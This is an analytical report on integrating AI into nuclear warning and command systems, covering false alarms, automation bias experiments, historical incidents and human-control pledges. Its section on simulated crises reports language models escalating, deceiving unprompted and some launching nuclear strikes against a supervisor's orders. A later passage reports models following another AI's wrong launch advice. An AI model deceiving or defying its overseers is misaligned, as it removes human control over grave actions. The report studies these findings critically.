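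How much information AI would lose also depends on whether it adds a step to the chain or replaces existing ones. If each of three people has an 80% chance of passing on an important caveat, it reaches the end about 51% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Adding a language model that keeps the caveat 70% of the time would reduce this to about 36%. But if the same model read the original report and replaced all three people, the caveat would survive 70% of the time, even though the model is less reliable than any one of them. The drawback is that those people might have noticed a mistake or known something that wasn't in the report.

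### What models do in simulated crises

Several research groups have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models acted as military or foreign policy decision-makers, with options ranging from messages and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Another model worked out the consequences of their actions. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation, sometimes suddenly.

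Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Even with better reasoning, models in their simulations used deception without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more in games with a deadline.

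It is hard to know what these results imply for a real crisis. The models were acting as decision-makers, whereas STRATCOM says it wants AI to support people. They may have treated the task as a game, and a long menu of nuclear options could encourage players to use them. Different instructions might have produced different behaviour. Human players sometimes escalate in war games too, and the figures above don't include a matched group of people for comparison. The newest models of late 2026 may escalate less, but the tendency persisted as models became more capable between the first of these studies and the last.

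The absence of concessions may be the most relevant finding for a planning tool. A model that never proposes backing down could give a president four well-argued options for a strike and none for ending the crisis, and the president might not notice the omission. The effect of deadlines is also worrying if it applies to other models, because a planning tool would probably be most useful when time is short.

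### Influence from outside the nuclear system

Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in images with AI, also worries about AI that is not formally part of NC3. Commanders adopt AI for conventional work because it is fast and useful. Its results then go into broader assessments, which can inform nuclear planning without any record that AI contributed. Leaders may not know that AI has influenced their understanding of events, and in a crisis they may have no time to ask.

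Two nuclear powers could be fighting a conventional war when image-recognition software wrongly identifies a dozen trucks leaving a base as mobile missile launchers. An analyst reports that the launchers have dispersed. Another office combines this report with a language model's summary of intercepted messages and concludes that the enemy may be preparing a nuclear strike. When two warning sensors raise an alarm a few hours later, the officers on the conference already think an attack is fairly likely. AI has therefore influenced their judgement even if the warning system contains none.

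That belief could matter as much as the alarm. In the earlier example with a possible shared fault, the chance of attack after the same two alarms was 1% in an ordinary hour and 91% in a crisis hour. A mistake about some trucks could therefore be a large part of the reason a false alarm looks like an attack.

Nuclear and conventional systems are also not well separated, since many NC3 systems support both kinds of mission, according to Saltini and colleagues. AI is already part of conventional war. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Agahi cites that war's strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Bad intelligence can mislead human planners as well, but software that speeds up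 targeting may leave them less time to find the error.

Shanahan also worries about errors passing from one model to another. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its new system to send results directly to other software as well as to people. If four models in a row were each right 98% of the time, all four would be right only about 92% of the time, assuming independent errors. Three agencies using the same model might also all misread the same image and appear to confirm one another. Each could truthfully say it had done its own analysis, so asking whether they shared a source might not reveal the problem.

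An enemy could also cause errors deliberately. Shanahan describes faked recordings of leaders and disinformation written by language models to manipulate the indicators that warning analysts watch. Correll has argued that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

None of this is entirely new. In 1984 the KGB's London station turned a newspaper story into a top-priority cable. Shanahan accepts that some of the effects might be much the same as before AI, and he gives no example of a nuclear decision that AI has influenced in this way. He makes a good case that the path exists, but nobody knows how often a serious error would reach the end of it.

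His judgement of language models needs some updating. In September 2025 he called even the most advanced ones "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. They have since become much better at long and difficult tasks, so "brittle" is less fair now, although good average performance is weak evidence about very unusual situations. The crisis simulations partly support "skewed". "Opaque" has held up best. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for understanding how these models work internally are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts would all accept. A leader might therefore have no good way to check a model's unexpected conclusion within minutes, even if the model were a better analyst than most people.

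### AI as a check on false alarms

The best argument for using AI comes from the history of false alarms. In most of the cases described earlier, evidence that the alarm was false already existed, but people needed time to find it or never received it. In 1979 and 1980 the evidence was in the sensor data, and in 1995 it was in a Norwegian notice that never reached the Russian radar crews.

Agahi suggests that AI could remove false tracks, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and recognise when unusual readings come from a faulty sensor. Older software already did some of this, including comparing infrared signatures and catching corrupted messages at NORAD. Machine learning might do these jobs better. Language models could also search ordinary documents for a harmless explanation, which older software could hardly do at all.

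With access to the right files, a language model might have found the Norwegian notice within seconds of the rocket appearing on radar. It might also have connected the missiles launched from near the Kuril Islands in March 1980 with reports of Soviet training. It could keep several explanations open, such as an attack, a test, a falling rocket body and a computer fault, and show the evidence for each with links to the original reports, which a tired duty officer would find difficult. Software also has no career to protect, although developers can unintentionally train models to tell people what they want to hear.

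An independent AI system that searches for shared faults could be of great benefit. In the crisis hour described earlier, nearly all the doubt left after two alarms came from a possible fault of this kind. Suppose the AI system finds 95% of such faults and wrongly reports one during 1% of real attacks.

| Result of the search | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| No search | about 91% |
| Fault found | about 9% |
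| No fault found | about 99.5% |
| No fault found, if the system detects only half of all faults | about 95% |

If the system found a fault, the president would have a very good reason to wait. But a report of no fault could make people overconfident, as the last two rows show. Engineers might have measured the 95% detection rate on faults they already knew about, while the system caught only half of the new ones. An officer who heard "no fault found" would then think the chance of a false alarm was about 0.5% when it was really about 5%.

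AI might also save some time. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect the missiles at minute 1 and warning teams report their confidence at minute 4. If software did the same analysis in five seconds, and officers could act on it at once, the president might have almost nine minutes to decide instead of six. But software couldn't make the radars detect the missiles before minute 10, and it wouldn't do much to shorten the five minutes allowed for reaching the president and the advisers.

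These benefits depend on conditions that are easy to miss in a demonstration. The fault-finding system would need its own access to the raw sensor data, because it might share a computer's fault if all its data came through that computer. Engineers would have to test it on faults and launches kept out of its training data. Officials would also have to let the search software read files that other agencies guard closely. Better search software would not have helped the Russian radar crews without access to the foreign ministry's mail.

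The display would have to show alternative explanations and missing data instead of reducing them to one score. The Defense Innovation Unit's requirements for transparent reasoning and provenance would help if contractors met them. Officers would also have to question the results without dismissing good ones, and whether they do depends on how people respond to advice from machines.

Commanders would also have to spend the saved minutes checking the warning. If they instead brought the president a launch recommendation earlier, the president would decide sooner, with the same satellite data and still no radar confirmation.

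## How people respond to advice from machines

Officers can misuse a good decision-support system by trusting it too much or too little. A decision-support system is software that gathers, combines or displays information, or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Psychologists call excessive trust automation bias, and it can lead to errors of commission and omission. An officer commits an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as reporting an attack that appears on the display when the sensors have detected nothing. Ignoring an odd radar track because the software hasn't raised an alarm is an error of omission.

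*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites flight-simulator experiments in which people used very good but imperfect automation. They tended to miss problems that the system hadn't pointed out, and to trust the system even when their training suggested the plane was in danger.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people chose human forecasters over an algorithm they had seen do better, and that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make a mistake.

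A person can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose an officer judges 80% of tracks correctly, the software judges 95% correctly, each track is either a missile or harmless, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 230 times, and the software will be right in 190 of them (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.2). An officer who always defers to the software will follow wrong advice in the other 40, but would make 190 mistakes by never deferring. Deferring becomes a bias when the officer does it despite a good reason to doubt the software in a particular case, such as a sensor known to be broken.

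### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

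In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Participants could keep their answer or change it.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after advice from the AI. The figure was 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people learn AI's limits as they learn more about it.

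But these percentages measure how often people changed their minds, whether or not they were right to, so the drop from 25% to 16% could reflect better judgement or just more stubbornness. There is some evidence of better judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

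Participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing has little to lose by taking advice, whereas a trained radar operator would often have better reasons to disagree. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

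### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Young, university-educated public |
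|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which people switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of switching in rounds where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. They also concluded that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias.

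The number of rounds casts doubt on the conclusion about aversion. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and the advice came from the AI in about 44% of rounds, so cadets should have received AI advice in about 519 easy rounds (236 × 5 × 0.44). Kahn and colleagues' total is 516. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580, and their total is 1,592. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. If they do, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept the answer was counted as having rejected correct advice. The true rate of aversion would then be much lower than 44%, and the two groups might differ after all. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, because they count only people who switched.

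It isn't clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets had volunteered for the survey, were better at recognising the aircraft, and took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also more excited about AI than the civilians were, but less likely to think it more accurate than people. No career officers took part.

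### An experiment closer to a nuclear warning

An undergraduate thesis tested automation bias in a nuclear crisis by showing 113 people five imaginary confrontations between the United States and North Korea. For each one, participants had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. Even if they spent all of that time reading, they had only about four seconds per indicator.

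One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system, though the author had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The assessments had been reasonable every time for one of the groups that saw them, while the other had once seen a fairly safe situation rated as far too risky.

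In the fifth crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| What participants had seen | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been reliable four times | 31.4% |
| An AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The reliable AI more than tripled the share of people who launched. Its assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators, so it contained no new evidence about North Korea. Participants might still have thought the AI was better at interpreting the indicators, especially since they had so little time. But four good results are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed a third of the time would get four cases right in a row about 20% of the time ((2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20).

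The sample was small, and the percentages fit 3 launches among 34 people, 11 among 35 and 4 among 44, so the main result depends on a few decisions. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and only 7% knew much about nuclear security. No group received the same advice from a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive. The experiment therefore gives some reason to worry about automation bias in a nuclear crisis, but not a good estimate of its size.

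The author also ran the experiment on two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither launched in the fifth crisis without AI advice, but with advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. If officials used one model to check another's warning, the second model might therefore repeat the first one's mistake, at least if it saw the first one's conclusion.

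### What makes people rely on a machine more or less

In the thesis, seeing the AI fail once brought the launch rate back to about that of the group without AI, which suggests that training should include failures. But the AI was wrong in the only crisis tested, so someone who simply ignored it would also have done well. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish healthy caution from algorithm aversion. An officer who saw one dramatic failure in training might later ignore a correct warning.

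A good record can also make people careless. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for nuclear warning, where engineers try to make failures as rare as possible. An officer might work with a system for years without seeing it fail, then have only minutes to recognise its first serious mistake.

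The evidence is mixed on whether people change their answers more often when an AI adviser is described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described this way and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Comparable civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' exact rates are uncertain because elsewhere in the paper the overall switching rates are about twice as high for both groups. In the full sample of 9,000, describing the AI as well tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points. The description had more effect on people who already trusted AI than on people who distrusted it.

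Giving more weight to a well-tested system makes sense only while the test results still apply, and they might not under wartime jamming.

The results on knowledge of AI also conflict. Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people knew more about it, which might help explain why the better-informed cadets did well. But when Kahn and colleagues analysed the rounds with wrong advice, background in AI did not predict who followed it. However, they tested only for a steady increase or decrease, so they could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

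### Stanislav Petrov's report

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether to believe a computer's warning of a nuclear attack. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a new network of satellites watching American missile fields. A siren sounded, and a wall panel lit up with "LAUNCH". According to Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), the system gave the warning "high reliability". The system went on to report five missiles in total, and the panel showed "MISSILE ATTACK".

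There were no missiles. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, which can happen near the autumn equinox when the sun, the missile field and the satellite line up. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce background light from the Earth, but that night the angle greatly increased it. The sensors detected real light, and the software wrongly classified it as missile launches.

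Petrov knew things that the software did not take into account. His instructors had told him that an American attack would involve a massive number of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. He had also helped write the system's software and knew it well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

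The small number of missiles was useful evidence of a false alarm, if Petrov's instructors were right about American plans. Suppose the system would show so few missiles at the start of 5% of real attacks and in 50% of false alarms. Seeing only five would then cut the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were. But the same reasoning could have led him to dismiss a limited or accidental launch.

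Petrov also noted that no ground radar had confirmed the launches. This was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning and would not have detected missiles from Montana until roughly halfway through their flight. According to Russia Matters, he had ten minutes to decide. If so, the radars would have shown nothing by then even if the attack had been real.

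Petrov later put the chance of a real attack at 50%, according to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, but he called his superiors and reported a false alarm. His report was another case of uncertainty absorption, because his superiors apparently heard that the alarm was false, though Petrov thought it might well be real.

Podvig (2025) says in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov reported his assessment to a higher command centre. Popular accounts often get this wrong. The Conversation says that he chose not to inform his superiors, and even Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that he "took no action".

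Petrov's superiors probably knew about the alarm anyway. Russia Matters writes that the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, the top military command. Podvig is less sure how the procedure worked. He thinks a "massive launch" alarm may have gone up automatically, while lower command centres might have had to evaluate other alarms first. Petrov recalled that the General Staff was calling him for information, which suggests that it had already received something.

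Petrov also lacked the power to order or prevent a launch. Podvig says that Soviet leaders would first have had to hold a conference call and issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order to the forces. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. Bruce Blair argued instead that leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack had begun and had only a couple of minutes to decide.

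Podvig's argument seems stronger, because the Soviet Union had designed its forces and procedures to retaliate after absorbing an attack. But he acknowledges that the system technically allowed a launch based on warning alone. A wrong report from Petrov could also have made a preliminary command more likely during an already tense autumn. So his judgement mattered, though it probably wasn't the only thing that prevented a nuclear war.

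The details remain uncertain. Podvig writes that documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents is "virtually nonexistent", and most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. One such history even dates the alarm to July. The main source for what Petrov thought during those minutes is his own account, given years later.

Petrov is a good example of someone resisting automation bias, but we can't tell from one correct decision how well he could distinguish real attacks from false ones. An officer who called every alarm false would also have been right that night. After he overruled the computer, investigators criticised him for not writing down events as they happened, and he believed they wanted to blame him for flaws in the system. Officers who expect that treatment have a reason to pass a warning on and let someone else reject it.

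### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system made the opposite decision during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot's automated systems had mistaken the aircraft for enemy missiles. The crews could decide whether to fire, but they trusted the identification.

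Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews, so automation bias seems to be part of the explanation. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of relying on the automated settings. This makes it harder to say how much the operators' own bias contributed, because a crew could follow its procedures exactly and still accept a wrong identification. The SAC controller who alerted the bomber crews in June 1980 was also following standing instructions.

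On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a failure to trust a machine. They write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Other accounts of the Navy's investigation support the narrower claim that the crew misread or misremembered correct data, rather than rejecting good advice from a computer. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but Aegis had not labelled it an airliner. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and was probably a fighter, and on this version he acted on what they told him.

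| Case | What the system showed | What was there | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missile launches | Probably sunlight on clouds | Reported a false alarm |
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | An airliner | Reported a descending fighter and shot it down |
| Patriot, 2003 | Enemy missiles | Two friendly aircraft | Shot them down |

More accurate software might have prevented the Patriot shootdowns, but it would have done little to help the Vincennes if the data were already correct. Its captain needed an accurate account of what was on the screen. These cases can't show how often crews make either kind of mistake, because people investigate disasters much more thoroughly than the many occasions when a crew reads a display correctly.

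### A leader who never sees the screen

A president who relied on a staff's reports would be in a position more like the Vincennes captain's than Petrov's. None of the experiments above tested decisions based on staff reports. Their participants received the advice directly, knew whether it came from a machine, and could usually compare it with some of the evidence. Horowitz and Kahn chose their aircraft task because relatively low-level military personnel, not White House officials, would do that kind of work.

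Suppose software gives a warning a score of 95%, the duty officer accepts it, and a general tells the president that NORAD has high confidence, without mentioning the software. The president's trust or distrust of AI would not affect their response, because they would not have been told that AI was involved. Any automation bias in the duty officer's assessment could still influence the president, who would take the assessment for a human judgement.

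A staff gives more protection against wrong warnings when its members examine the evidence separately. Suppose each of three officers would accept a wrong warning 8% of the time, roughly the cadets' rate. If all three examined the evidence separately and their errors were independent, they would all accept a wrong warning about once in 2,000 times (0.08³ ≈ 0.0005). If one examined it and the other two relied on that officer's report, all three would accept a wrong warning 8% of the time, and the president would hear three officers agree just as in the first case.

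The cadets responded to how well tested an adviser was said to be, but hardly distinguished between AI and human analysts, changing 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. If leaders behave similarly, calling a system "extensively tested" could influence them more than calling it AI. But the cadets were young people identifying aircraft, and a president deciding about nuclear weapons may respond differently.

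Errors of omission are even harder to judge. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure them, because participants had no chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice. If officers in a real command post relied on software to flag attacks and it missed one, nobody would call the president, so the president's own attitude to machines would make no difference.

Researchers could study the missing step by putting an officer between the software and the decision-maker. One group of decision-makers would see the software's warning, a second would hear about it from an officer, and a third would hear from an officer who had seen only the underlying evidence. The software would sometimes be wrong, including by missing a real attack. The officers would have to choose their own words, because with a fixed script researchers couldn't observe how an officer turns a score of 95% into "high confidence".

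## What human control over automated support would require

If a general told a president that NORAD had "high confidence" in a warning, and software had produced that judgement, the president would still give any launch order personally. Most official promises of human control over nuclear weapons cover at least that much. But people use the phrase for three different claims, and one can be true while the others are false:

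- Authorisation: crews cannot launch a nuclear weapon until a person with the authority orders it.
- Checking: a person can examine the evidence behind a warning or an option, with enough time, access and skill to find a mistake.
- Real choice: the person could have decided otherwise. They had an alternative, knew about it, and would have acted differently if the evidence had pointed the other way.

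In June 1980, the SAC controller learned by phone that NORAD had no sign of a launch, but standing instructions still required the controller to alert the bombers. The controller could partly check the warning but had little choice. Petrov could question the computer and choose what to report, but he had no authority over a launch. An American president has that authority and can legally refuse to launch, but in a fast attack would have almost no way to check the evidence.

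Human control requires more than stronger authorisation. A rule that two officers must turn their keys together prevents either from launching alone, but both act on the same order, and neither knows what the radars detected.

### What governments have promised

In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper to the United Nations on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states. They pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Because of the word "informing", the pledge also covers the warning and planning that precede a decision.

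It is hard to say what the pledge requires for automatic filtering. DSP satellites have discarded signals below a threshold since the 1970s without anyone approving each discard, and a discarded signal could be critical to informing a president. The three governments presumably meant to allow thresholds that people set in advance. But by that standard, a model that people had trained and approved years earlier might also count as under human control, even if nobody on duty could check its output.

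Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. Almost the same sentence appeared in the State Department's 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI. The published declaration leaves it out and does not mention nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement covers authorisation and arguably implies a real choice, since a decision requires more than one possible outcome. It does not cover the evidence on which the decision is based.

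In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress stated as policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* quotes this statement. The principle concerns execution, so crews who turned their keys by hand would satisfy it even if software had written the president's whole briefing.

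In 2026 the United States told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that it would always keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions. It has therefore kept the word "informing" through a change of administration. Russia told the conference in its report that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". In March 2026 Admiral Correll told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission, where they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data. His testimony makes the meaning of "informing" a practical question, though it doesn't show that AI is inside NC3, because STRATCOM does much besides nuclear warning.

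The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Its preamble expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", which is close to the problem of filtering, but the preamble does not call for any action. The resolution does not define "control" or "oversight".

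Mexico proposed the resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. France voted against it in committee even though the text takes note of France's own pledge. It may have accepted the principle but objected to the Assembly making demands about its command system.

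The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition* reports that autumn's committee votes on other resolutions but not on this subject, so the 2025 count is still the best guide to governments' positions. Such resolutions are generally not legally binding.

Two other meetings in 2026 changed little. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the first UN exchange on military AI, which governments and non-governmental organisations held in June. Kimball calls the exchange inconclusive. On 4 December, 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas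 nucleares* (Periódico Zócalo, 2026).

| Commitment | Authorisation | Checking | Real choice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US paper, 2022 | Yes | Partly, through "informing" | Not stated | Political pledge that doesn't mention AI |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Implied at most | Not binding |
| US authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | Yes, for carrying out an order | No | No | Statement of policy in law |
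| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Partly, through "oversight" | Not stated | Not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes | Partly, through "informing" | Not stated | National policy |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Probably | Unclear | Partly, through "judgment" | National policy |

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that the main initiatives on military AI did not deal adequately with decision support. Some newer proposals still concentrate on authorisation. Kimball wants "firebreaks", such as keeping warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems, so that a software fault could not launch a missile directly. But an article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from seizing control of the weapons does little to prevent unintended launches. A president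 who believed a false warning could give a valid order that no firebreak would stop. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He would also bar AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, which would keep AI out of one stage of filtering.

### Extending meaningful human control to advice

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Its advocates wanted to rule out control that was only a formality. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply the idea to decision-support systems. They think the most important job of the person using such a system is to catch failures the software can't catch itself.

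They start from a 2021 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. It says people must be able to assess whether an autonomous weapon is limited to lawful targets, and to intervene if it isn't. In their version for decision support, the people deciding must be in a position to:

- assess whether what the software claims to have detected is true
- form a considered, well-informed judgement about its recommendations
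- evaluate the probable effects of acting on them
- filter the software's information and advice.

Amoroso and colleagues recommend displays designed for people under stress, which might be built to slow down high-stakes decisions. They also want clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and training that makes officers sceptical of software as well as familiar with it. They would prefer a treaty but would settle for national doctrine and military manuals.

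One example from conventional war is Israel's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told +972 Magazine and Local Call that officers might spend about 20 seconds on a person the software had marked, mostly to confirm that the target was male. If the reports are accurate, a human authorised every strike but had time for hardly any checking. One source also said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, which would give officers a reason not to reject a target even though they could.

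Amoroso and colleagues overstate the contrast between that time pressure, which they say commanders created, and the pressure in nuclear warning, which they say is inherent because a missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Physics sets the flight time, but a government chooses whether to try to launch its ICBMs before the warheads land. If it planned to ride out the attack, its leader would have much longer to decide.

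### The proposal applied to a missile warning

Supporters of AI hope that faster processing will give leaders more time. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this because people would have to use the saved time to check the software. Even if a system is very accurate, people can't tell from its accuracy alone whether a particular alarm is one of its rare mistakes. Machine-learning systems also make errors that a person looking at the same scene would avoid, and often can't give a usable explanation.

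On Blair's timeline, software might save almost three minutes. If officers then spent four minutes on extra checks before calling anyone, the president would have about a minute less to decide than now. But officers could check the warning during the five minutes or so it takes to reach the president and the advisers. This wouldn't delay the decision, though the president would get more calls about false alarms. The time argument therefore holds for checks that officers must finish before calling, but is much weaker for checks they can do while the call is being set up.

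An officer doesn't always need to know why software classified a bright spot as a missile, if a separate radar can show whether anything is there. Not knowing why is a bigger problem when there is no independent evidence to check, as when software predicts that an enemy is about to launch.

The proposal sets four conditions for "the people deciding", but no single person in the American system could meet them all. NORAD's crews could assess a detection but not the effects of a nuclear strike. STRATCOM's planners could estimate those effects, but only the president could reject the advice. The conditions would therefore have to apply to the chain as a whole. Even then, each person in it could do their own part well while the president still heard only "high confidence". Clear responsibilities don't ensure that people pass on their doubts, so the proposal should also require that doubts that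 could change the decision reach the person making it.

A president who had just woken up and had six minutes to decide might not manage a considered judgement even without AI. If the standard is taken literally, launch under attack rarely meets it. Amoroso and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but they raise a related legal problem. A state may use force in self-defence, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest but mistaken belief that it is under attack would excuse its use of force. The debate has mostly concerned cyberattacks. If an honest belief alone were enough, a government would have less legal reason to check its software carefully.

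### Sources and sensor data

In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for turning the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Several possible safeguards would each restore something that the chain tends to lose. There seem to be no public trials of these safeguards with AI in a nuclear command post, so the evidence comes from past alarms and other kinds of work.

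Provenance labels would help a listener avoid counting one source twice. Software can attach a label almost instantly, but the label is lost if an officer reads out the conclusion without it. Shanahan wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options. A label that said only "AI" probably wouldn't help much. The West Point cadets responded about equally to AI and human advice, and if AI processes most of STRATCOM's data, most reports will carry the label and readers will stop noticing it. A more useful label would list the sensors or documents the software used and the other reports that relied on them, and show whether a person had compared the output with those sources.

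An inspector could pick 60 statements at random from the record of an exercise and try to trace each one to its original source. If all 60 could be traced, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the statements were untraceable. Comparing the software's logs with analysts' disclosures would catch those who had used a language model without saying so.

Of these measures, giving command posts access to sensor-level evidence has the best historical record. In November 1979, officers with direct sensor data noticed within a minute that the attack didn't look real. Such access would mainly restore the information lost when software merges conflicting signals into one track. Each command post would need its own data links and people trained to read the data. Comparing the sensor data with the merged tracks would also take time, as it did under SAC's rules after June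 1980.

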